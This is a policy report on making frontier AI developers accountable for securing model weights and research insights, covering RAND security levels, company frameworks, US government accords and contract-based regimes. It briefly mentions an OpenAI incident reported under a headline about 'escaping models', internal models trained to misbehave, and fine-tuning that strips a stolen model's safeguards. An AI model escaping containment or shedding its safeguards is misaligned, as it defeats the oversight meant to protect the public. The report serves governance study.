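# Holding for-profit AI developers accountable for protecting sensitive technology

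## What needs protecting, and what accountability means

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models among the most capable available. They sell access to their models, mostly as an online service, but keep secret the models themselves and much of what they know about making them. Some of these secrets could do harm if stolen. A thief might use a stolen model to break into computer networks or, as models improve, to get help with a biological weapon. Most of the people hurt would be neither customers nor shareholders of the developer. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about how to make a profit-seeking firm answer to those people for its security.

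### What a frontier developer holds

The most valuable item is the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The American research organisation RAND (2024), whose report on protecting weights supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate, concentrated on them because they contain everything expensive about a model in one file. RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights, but RAND considered this harder to keep secret than the weights and thought a thief might infer it from them.

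Theft of customer data also does lasting damage, and nobody can recall those copies either. But a bank can cancel a stolen card number, and a customer can change a stolen password. Stolen weights keep working on any suitable set of computers, and the developer cannot switch them off or even see what the thief does with them.

The safeguards go too. A developer that runs its own model can block dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, all of which happens on its own servers. The model's trained habit of refusing such requests does sit in the weights, but whoever holds the weights can train it away. Microsoft and NVIDIA made this point about openly published models in guidance that Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reported: fine-tuning, a short further round of training, can weaken a model's protections and leave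 it as good at its tasks as before. A thief with a copied file can do whatever a lawful downloader can. By 2024 RAND already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. (Where a developer publishes its weights on purpose, guarding the remaining copies achieves nothing, so the question of security against theft concerns the models that developers keep closed.)

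Algorithmic insights are a different kind of secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include better ways to train a model, refine it after the main training run, and run it cheaply. Across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

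Weights are a huge file that a company can lock in one place, while insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are small enough to leak in a conversation at a party. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about such human channels, including employees who reveal something by accident. A thief who steals weights can use that one model immediately. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to act on it. Accountability is also harder to enforce for insights, because an inspector can check who has access to a file much more easily than what a researcher remembers after changing jobs.

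Source code overlaps with both. The code that trains a model contains many of the insights, and the code that stores and serves the weights can show an attacker where to look for a way in.

The last group is models that the public never sees. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, lists several types that developers use internally. Some help with the company's own research or monitor other models. "Helpful-only" versions lack the usual safeguards so that researchers can measure what a model can do, which means a thief would not need to remove those safeguards. "Model organisms" are deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. Others have extra skill or fewer restrictions in a risky field such as hacking. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed an incident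 in July 2026 that occurred during a hacking test and involved both guardrail-free versions of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable model that it had not yet released.

### Attackers and security levels

The protection a system needs depends on who might attack it. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed to stop the attacker class of the same number. The table shows both scales and, for each security level, one of the many controls that RAND's 2024 report introduces at that level.

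| Level | Attacker to stop | Resources behind one operation | One control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, so that a password alone does not open an account |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and never on staff laptops |
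| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far less money but real access | Authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
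| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | Outside production use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system has all the controls of SL1 to SL3. The main threat shifts from crime to espionage between SL3 and SL4. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that such a state cares about most, and RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

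The SL4 control in the table shows how the size of the weights can help the defender. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, a full copy needs about 23 days to leave the building, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of the 32 experts whom RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and a serious nuisance to legitimate users. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at higher levels. On the strongest attackers, opinions ranged from the view that SL3 controls would suffice to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

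The scale is a structured summary of expert judgement, and nobody has calibrated it against measured break-ins. RAND described its 2024 lists of controls as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since made part of the scale more exact by turning SL3 into 262 controls, adapted from a US government catalogue of security measures and designed for adoption in steps over six to 12 months. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, the top level. In August 2026, its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argued that proven technology already suffices for data centres that only run finished models, though under tight operating limits.

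These levels all concern weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a parallel scale for insights, and note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. A claim that a developer "is at SL3" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the asset.

### Where developers stand

There are few published estimates of the industry's current security level, and they have little evidence behind them. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no company was meeting SL3, but he gave no evidence for this. He posted the paper online in July 2025, but it is dated September 2024, so it is safer to treat the claim as describing the industry at the earlier date.

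*Closing the AI Security Gap* judged in mid-2026 that security at frontier companies was "broadly equivalent" to SL3. This estimate is somewhat better supported. The essay cites Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which describes a control from the SL4 list (computers run only software that the company has approved in advance) and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic applied those limits in its network, whereas SL4 calls for limits in hardware. For OpenAI, the essay found some signs of similar steps but less public detail. It also cites recent lapses at Anthropic as a sign of a low baseline, which is slightly inconsistent with its own estimate.

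The two judgements need not conflict, since companies may well have improved between them. But both come from outsiders, and the better-supported one relies on a company's description of itself. A list of a company's controls also doesn't show how well they work, because one forgotten copy of the weights on a badly guarded server can defeat the other controls. No public audit settles the matter. If the higher estimate is right, developers can probably stop criminals and most disgruntled employees, but still cannot count on stopping an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency.

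### What accountability means

In this report, a developer is accountable for security when it has a duty to protect sensitive technology and a standard to meet, someone else checks its compliance, and it faces consequences for failure. If any one of these is missing, the others are much less effective. For example, a company that publishes a security policy has set itself a standard, but the public has to take the company's word for its security if outsiders cannot check whether it follows the policy and nothing happens when it does not.

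These parts correspond closely to the findings of *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which studied how other American industries enforce security. The paper uses the term "compliance regime" for the body, rules, checks and penalties that together make an industry follow a security standard. Every regime it examined had four elements to some extent.

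The duty depends on leadership and institutional capacity, because it binds only if some body has the authority and staff to impose it. The American electricity industry's reliability organisation ran a voluntary regime for years, and some companies did not fully follow it. In 2005 Congress gave the organisation the power to penalise them. Legal power is also of little use without staff. Between 2010 and 2023, the federal office that enforces health-data rules lost 30 per cent of its investigators, and breaches rose sharply.

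Security requirements are the standard companies are held to. They can prescribe particular measures, or specify an outcome and leave the method to the company. RAND defines SL3 by an outcome (stopping crime syndicates and insiders), while its 262 controls are closer to prescribed measures. Requirements also become outdated. An independent review of the security programme for chemical plants found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and some plants no longer thought it relevant to them.

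Mitch and colleagues call the check compliance verification, but their category is wider than the definition above. It includes self-attestation, a firm's own signed statement that it meets a standard. That statement may be a useful record to hold against the firm later, but it is not a check by someone else. Outside checks can also fail. In the payment-card industry, some tools used to scan merchants' systems missed known weaknesses, and merchants with serious security holes sometimes received certificates.

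Enforcement means that breaking the rules has a consequence, which can be a fine, the loss of a benefit such as a government contract, or public exposure. The chemical programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce its rules.

The study's four elements rest mainly on case studies of regimes in other sectors. The text refers to seven regimes, but one table lists eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, contractors with classified information, defence contractors, cloud services for government, health data and payment cards. A later table leaves out the cloud programme. The researchers also held 17 interviews from January to March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, chiefly about where developers struggle and how government could help. Few of those people worked at an AI lab at the time, and some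 federal officials hesitated to take part during a change of administration.

Mitch and colleagues report that regimes with a weak element achieve less compliance and leave more gaps. But little public data exists on how secure the regulated organisations are, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion about which approach produces the best security. This is the most important limit of their four elements, which work well as a checklist for spotting what a proposal lacks but cannot be used to rank proposals.

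### The problem, and six answers to it

A developer pays the whole price of its own security, in money and in slower research. If thieves take a model all the same, the developer loses valuable property, but much of the harm may fall on the victims of whatever the thieves do next. Economists call a harm of this kind an externality: it falls on people outside the firm whose decision caused it. A firm that weighs only its own losses will tend to stop spending before the public would want it to. How large that gap is for AI developers is disputed, since they have strong commercial reasons of their own to guard their secrets. The disagreement over accountability is largely about whether the gap needs closing from outside, and who should close it. There are six main views:

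- Developers should set and police their own standards, and government should help with intelligence, staff vetting and testing.
- Government should use its purchasing power, and give contracts only to developers that meet its security terms.
- The law should set a security standard for every developer of high-risk models, and independent auditors should check it.
- A developer should need a licence before it trains, releases or exports the most capable models.
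- Developers should pay for the harm that follows from poor security, with insurers to price the risk and disclosure rules to expose it.
- The state should direct the development of the most capable models itself, and take charge of protecting them.

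## The case for self-regulation with government help

The case for self-regulation starts with a frontier developer's own interest in keeping its weights and insights secret, because a rival who stole them would avoid most of the cost of producing them. The developer also knows better than any official where copies of a model are stored, which staff need them and which controls hinder researchers, and it can change those controls in days. Government rules can become outdated, as the guidance for chemical plants did, and developers would then have to spend money on threats that no longer matter much.

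On this view, developers mainly lack help that only a government can give. A company knows only about the attacks it detects on its own network, whereas an intelligence agency that watches a foreign hacking group may learn of an operation before it starts. Government teams can test a developer's defences by trying to break in, using methods closer to a hostile state's than those of most commercial testers. Employers can check an applicant's references and public records, but only a government can search classified files for ties to a foreign intelligence service.

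Mitch and colleagues include all of these in their version of self-regulation, along with joint work on security standards. Such help matters most from SL4 upwards, where the attackers are states, because even a highly motivated company may not know how to keep a state out. Even so, they rate this approach low on both the security it would achieve and likely compliance, since it would improve only particular areas, and only at firms that choose to take part. It scores best on burden, because each firm picks its own practices. These ratings are the researchers' judgement and depend partly on how far commercial incentives already push firms towards good security, which is disputed.

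### What the companies have promised

Several large developers have published policies that tie security to what their models can do. They usually promise to apply a certain level of protection if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous capability.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* grades models in a few risky fields, including biology and hacking. A model that reaches the High level must be protected to the High security standard. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. ailabwatch, a blog critical of developers' safety policies, considered the High standard too vague to tell whether a company met it. The standard covers sensible themes but does not specify which attackers it should stop, and the blog's author guessed that it amounted to SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI promised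 to define a stricter standard for the next level, Critical.

A model reached that level sooner than the critics expected. A model counts as Critical in hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. ailabwatch thought this threshold very high. About 16 months after publishing the threshold, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had crossed it. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that by 18 August OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and was rewriting the framework. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, and began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

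Supporters of self-regulation can point to OpenAI's speed. It published its finding the day after reaching it and accepted a delay, and few regulators could have moved as fast. But OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and decided when Astra was ready for release. Two weeks before classing the model as Critical, it was still rewriting the document outsiders might have used to judge that decision. And the company's account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mostly concerns keeping the model from doing harm, through monitoring, alignment and containment, which is related to but separate from protecting it against theft.

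Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. The version ailabwatch reviewed recommended protection ranging from about SL2 to about SL4, with the highest level for AI that can do AI research essentially without human involvement and about SL3 for slightly less capable systems. DeepMind repeatedly called these levels recommendations. The reviewer found no detail that made the plans credible and no mechanism for holding the company to them.

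Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) is based on a list of catastrophes. If a model would uniquely enable one of them, Meta promises to stop development and limit access to a few experts. It also promises to protect the model against theft, but only as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The last condition allows Meta to forgo security measures that cost too much, even for the models it considers most dangerous.

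A more basic weakness is that some companies' safeguards can depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. DeepMind's adoption of its own measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This is partly reasonable, because one company's strong security protects the public less if criminals can already get an equally capable model elsewhere. But when several companies reserve the same right, the least careful developer can lead all the others to weaken their safeguards.

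The companies also have no good way to reassure each other. As ailabwatch points out, a developer that wants to prove its security level to competitors cannot simply do so, and each may reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners. The blog expects the strongest security, SL5, to be expensive mainly because it slows research down, so a company that adopts it alone falls behind. It also thinks that SL5 would take a couple of years to put in place, too long to wait until a model clearly needs it. These points come from the author's conversations with security specialists and not from measured costs. If they are right, though, even developers that sincerely want strong security would need an outside body to check everyone. (In California the law now obliges the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes the promises less voluntary than they were.)

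### How Anthropic changed its promises

Anthropic has the longest public record of revising such a policy. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and arranged its safeguards in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

The ASL-3 Security Standard aims to protect Anthropic's weights against most attackers. It does not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company, or by about ten other groups with comparable resources. Among insiders, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025, when Anthropic extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it activated the standard for the first time, for its model Claude Opus 4.

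ailabwatch disputes that the change was minor. The exception covers employees who can request access to systems that process the weights, and this probably includes many people. An outsider who hacks one of those employees may gain the same access, so a company that is open to many insiders is open to many outsiders too. The blog presumes that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old wording in time. This is a guess about motive, although the timing fits. Whatever the reason, the revised standard falls short of SL3 as RAND defines it, because stopping an employee with real access is part of what SL3 means.

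The bigger change came in February 2026, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. That version already said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

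Anthropic gave several reasons. Language models were essentially chat programs when it wrote the first policy, but they can now browse the web, write and run code, and act over many steps, which has brought new risks. The company also argued that if one developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Finally, it noted that a single company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security, and cited RAND's view that SL5 would probably need help from national security agencies. This last reason supports the request for government help, but it also implies that self-regulation alone may not provide the strongest protection.

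Critics objected more to the reversal than to the reasoning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He still expected the new policy to influence what Anthropic does somewhat, but saw flexibility as its basic design principle.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic's policy as of July 2026, now separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, which appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. It moves the ASLs to an appendix and sets rules for external review, including how to choose reviewers and what access they get. So the company has loosened its duty to stop but kept outside checks, though it still decides what to do if reviewers find the security too weak.

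None of this proves bad faith. Anthropic published each version with a log of changes, and self-regulation is attractive because a company can quickly correct a mistaken rule. But the same speed lets the company relax a standard just before it becomes burdensome.

### Voluntary agreements with the government

The Trump administration has mostly backed this approach. On 2 June 2026 the President signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and it lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. They may also choose those partners together with officials. This is meant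 to give defenders, such as the operators of power grids and hospitals, a head start over attackers. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the test and the framework. Because the test is classified and participation is voluntary, outsiders have little way to judge how well the arrangement works.

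The order also offers little of the help described above. It sets up a clearinghouse in which government and industry find software flaws and coordinate repairs, which could make developers' own systems safer. But it contains no programme to warn developers about spies, test their defences or vet their staff. Its conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the government's access and seem intended to protect a model while officials handle it. They leave developers to decide how to protect their own copies.

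The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
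- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the Accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he called it a positive step in many ways, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

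The four layers, as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, cover how models behave and the harm they might do, but include no explicit promise to stop someone from copying the weights. This is the largest gap for security against theft. An auditor could confirm that a company meets the Accord without checking how well it guards its weights. A company might choose to include weight security, since controls that keep a model from getting out can also make it harder to steal, but the text does not require it.

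The check is also weaker than a regulator's would be. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and each company picks its own. Failure carries no penalty. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

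Officials held a follow-up meeting with the companies on 3 December and set the first dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee by the January date. In early December, it was too soon to know whether the companies would keep to these dates.

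The administration may also move beyond voluntary measures. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October and which has 120 days to report. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the force's head, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and is considering compulsory incident reports. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's charter includes the question of whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. Such a duty would apply to theft much more directly than the Accord does, while leaving developers free to choose their own protections.

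Two members of the US House, one from each party, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October. The bill addresses distillation, a kind of theft in which an outsider trains a model on another model's outputs to copy some of its abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, would define distillation attacks and work with companies on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. As MeriTalk notes, NIST would have to publish those standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for establishing them. The part on model theft covers only distillation, so a developer could follow every resulting standard and still store its weights carelessly.

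The bill went to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Certification by the industry itself

An industry can also bind its members more tightly than this. The best-known example in security is PCI DSS, the standard for businesses that handle payment cards. Five card companies (American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa) founded a council in 2006 to maintain it. The council writes the rules but leaves punishment to the card networks. Each network's contracts require compliance from the banks that process merchants' payments, and the banks in turn require it from the merchants. If a merchant breaks the rules, the network can fine the bank, which usually recovers the money from the merchant. In the worst case, the merchant can no longer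 take cards, which would ruin most shops.

The checks are weaker than the threat. Many merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire, and many also need regular website scans by a council-approved company. To test this process, Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao built a mock online shop in which they could switch 35 known flaws on and off, and tried six scanning services on it. They reported the results in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019). None of the services fully followed the council's own guidelines, and the shop received certificates while it still had serious flaws. The researchers also ran a simple tool of their own on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have made the site fail.

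One plausible reason is that merchants choose and pay the scanning company, which may lose customers if it is stricter than its competitors. The Accord's auditors could face the same pressure, since each developer hires its own auditor.

Mitch and colleagues sketch a similar scheme for AI, run by an industry consortium. A developer would register its model, assess itself, and then undergo a third-party audit. A committee would review the result and list certified developers in a public registry. Members would report incidents and submit to regular scans. If a member failed to comply, the consortium could order corrections, suspend or withdraw its certificate, and make the failure public. Membership would be voluntary, but members would have to follow the rules.

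The researchers see advantages in self-regulation with government help. Developers who write the rules may take them more seriously, and they know which controls are workable. But of the three compliance regimes the researchers designed, this one offers the weakest incentive to join, and the consortium might keep its standards lenient to avoid deterring members. The researchers rate it medium-low for both security and compliance, a little above plain self-regulation.

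The payment-card comparison suggests why the rating is not higher. Merchants follow the card networks' rules because they depend on the networks. A developer that lost its AI security certificate would suffer some embarrassment but could keep training and selling models. The scheme would work the same way only if a company that developers depend on refused to deal with those that lack a certificate.

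Cloud providers and chipmakers have that kind of power, since no developer can train a frontier model without computing hardware. But their business interests make them awkward enforcers. Google sells cloud computing but also builds frontier models, and both Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. Nvidia would lose sales if it cut developers off. Large business customers could insist on a certificate, but they care most about their own data, and a developer might protect that data well but its model weights poorly.

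The card industry also has a financial motive to enforce security that AI developers' suppliers lack. When thieves steal card numbers, banks within the payment system bear much of the cost of the fraud, so the industry has its own reasons to punish careless merchants. If thieves use stolen weights to attack a hospital, neither the cloud provider nor the chipmaker pays for the damage. The federal government has a direct interest in preventing such attacks, and developers want to keep it as a customer. It could play the card networks' role by refusing to buy from developers without a certificate, although the AI industry would then no longer be regulating itself.

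## The case for security as a condition of government contracts

The federal government already buys from most American frontier developers, so agencies can add security requirements to contracts they plan to sign anyway, send inspectors, and stop paying developers that don't comply. They don't need a new statute, because procurement law already lets them decide what they require of suppliers. A developer accepts these requirements by signing, which makes them harder to challenge in court than a regulation.

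The government can also pay for security that mainly protects outsiders and that the developer would not buy for itself, either through a higher contract price or by building secure facilities of its own. Defence contractors on cost-reimbursement contracts already recover reasonable security costs from the government. The developer is then selling security, which gives it a reason to do the job well.

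### Clearance for classified work

A company that wants classified work needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that it may hold classified information at a given site. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants most of these under the National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for a particular piece of work. DCSA then examines the company's ownership and record. The company's senior managers must obtain personal clearances, and the company must appoint a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. DCSA inspects the site afterwards and can withdraw the clearance, which ends the company's classified work.

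The ownership rules matter for AI developers because several have large foreign investors. A company must declare any foreign holder of 5 per cent or more of its shares. If that investor could influence the company, DCSA asks for protections in proportion to that influence. A board resolution excluding the investor from classified matters may be enough if the stake is small and carries no board seat. If the investor has a seat, the company may have to add cleared outside directors. A foreign owner with control may have to transfer its voting rights to cleared American citizens and keep little except the profits. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, held about 11 per cent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, so these rules would apply to OpenAI if it sought its own clearance.

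There is little public evidence on how well cleared companies keep secrets, and some of it is discouraging. Edward Snowden worked for a cleared contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, when he took National Security Agency files in 2013. Three years later, investigators found that another Booz Allen employee, Harold Martin, had been taking classified material home for years. Booz Allen kept its government business, though the failure was not the company's alone, since the government had granted both men personal clearances. Inspections have also been patchy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2018 that DCSA's predecessor had not reviewed about 60 per cent of cleared facilities in 2016. But that agency had some 12,000 facilities to cover, while there are only a handful of frontier developers.

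A bigger problem for AI is that the clearance covers only classified information that the government entrusts to a company. Weights that a developer trains with its own money and data are normally unclassified, so a developer could run an exemplary classified site while guarding its main store of weights poorly.

### From self-attestation to outside certification

The Pentagon protects sensitive but unclassified information through a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. A contractor that holds such information must apply 110 security requirements published by NIST, report a cyber incident within 72 hours, and preserve images of the affected systems for 90 days. At first the Pentagon let contractors attest to their own compliance. In 2019 auditors examined a sample of contractors and, according to Mitch and colleagues, found missing multifactor authentication, poor handling of known software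 flaws, and weak protection of the information the clause was meant to protect.

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. Contractors at the lowest level still assess themselves. Most of those with more sensitive information need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor, and government staff assess the few at the top. The Pentagon began adding CMMC to new contracts in November 2025 and scheduled widespread outside certification to start on 10 November 2026. So although contract terms can change without Congress, the Pentagon took about seven years to get from discovering that self-attestation had failed to replacing it on a large scale.

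In the meantime the False Claims Act gave the signed statements some force. A contractor that knowingly misstates its security to obtain payment may owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The Justice Department has announced a series of settlements over cybersecurity since it made this a priority in 2021, including these five:

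| Contractor | Year | Settlement | Alleged failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with security rules in defence and NASA contracts |
| Pennsylvania State University | 2024 | $1.25 million | Lacked required controls on 15 contracts |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | Reported a security score of 104 out of 110, and was slow to correct it after an outside assessor gave it −142 |
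| Raytheon, its parent RTX, and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Did work for 29 contracts on an internal system that lacked a required security plan |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | Ran a laboratory without required antivirus software and reported a misleading score |

The amounts are small for large companies: $8.4 million was roughly 0.01 per cent of RTX's 2024 sales of about $80.7 billion. But the Act also encourages reports from people whom an inspector might miss. The whistleblower in the Aerojet case, who had run the company's cybersecurity, received $2.61 million. An AI developer's security staff are the most likely to know about a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly guarded server, and a reward of that size would give them a strong reason to report it.

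They could use the Act this way only if the developer had promised the government something about its weights. The existing clause covers the Pentagon's information, wherever the contractor keeps it. Both the clause and CMMC also exempt contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, and an agency that buys the same AI service as everyone else may be buying such a product.

### Cloud authorisation and the original copy

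Federal agencies are supposed to use cloud services that have passed through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An accredited assessor tests each service against a low, moderate or high set of security controls, depending on how much damage a breach would do. Once one agency has authorised a service, others can reuse the assessment. The provider must keep scanning for weaknesses and can lose its authorisation.

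FedRAMP's main problem has been delay. Mitch and colleagues report that it struggled to keep up with the number of applicants, and that some agencies used uncertified services while they waited. A 2019 GAO survey suggests this was common, as 15 of 24 large agencies said they used cloud services that lacked FedRAMP authorisation, and one agency used 90. FedRAMP has since opened a faster track with more automated checks and given AI services priority. Officials who want a product badly enough will bypass a slow approval process, and they want frontier models very badly. A security condition in AI contracts therefore needs enough assessors from the first day.

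Even when FedRAMP works as intended, it is poorly suited to preventing model theft because it protects the copy that agencies use rather than the developer's own. Mitch and colleagues note that agencies could use OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude through clouds the government had already approved. This let the developers serve federal customers without applying the full set of controls to their own development systems. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and would presumably target the less protected one.

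### What a weapons laboratory's operator can lose

The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories provide the clearest example of a contractor losing money for failing to protect secrets. The department owns the laboratories and hires outside organisations to run them, an arrangement that goes back to the wartime bomb programme. It covers the operator's costs and pays a fee on top. In 1999 Congress told the department to fine contractors that mishandled classified information and to write fee reductions for such failures into their contracts.

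The resulting clause ties the reduction to the gravity of the breach:

- A failure that could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security costs the operator between 26 and 100 per cent of its fee for the period.
- If the likely damage is serious but falls short of that, the range is 11 to 25 per cent.
- Lesser failures that still create undue risk cost up to 10 per cent.

The department may go lower where there are mitigating circumstances. There are also civil penalties, originally up to $100,000 per violation. For certain nonprofit operators, the total in a year cannot exceed the fees the department paid them that year.

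The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until mid-2006. In 2004 the laboratory reported that two computer disks with classified data were missing, and its director stopped almost all work there. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and that someone had only made inventory labels for them. But the episode and a serious laser accident exposed enough bad practice that the Department of Energy cut the university's fee by two-thirds, paying $2.9 million out of a possible $8.7 million.

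In October 2006, police on a drug call found classified documents and memory sticks in the home of a former archivist who had worked at the laboratory for a subcontractor. By then a new company, Los Alamos National Security, had taken over the laboratory. It was a partnership of the university, the engineering firm Bechtel and others. In July 2007 the department proposed a civil penalty of $3 million for the university, because many of the underlying weaknesses dated from its time in charge, and $300,000 for the new company.

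The $3 million is about 34 per cent of the $8.7 million fee that the university could have earned in 2004. The new company's $300,000 penalty was about 0.4 per cent of the maximum fee under its contract, which was about $79 million a year. If the department had instead treated the breach as serious damage under the fee clause and charged it all to the new company, the company would have lost between $8.7 million and almost $20 million.

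The state can take a large part of an operator's fee, as it did at Los Alamos in 2004, when the university lost two-thirds of it. That loss did not lead the university to fix the weaknesses in time, perhaps partly because the fee was tiny next to its budget of billions of dollars a year. Besides the fines, the breach led the Energy Secretary to force out Linton Brooks, the official who oversaw the weapons laboratories, in January 2007.

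### Proposals for AI

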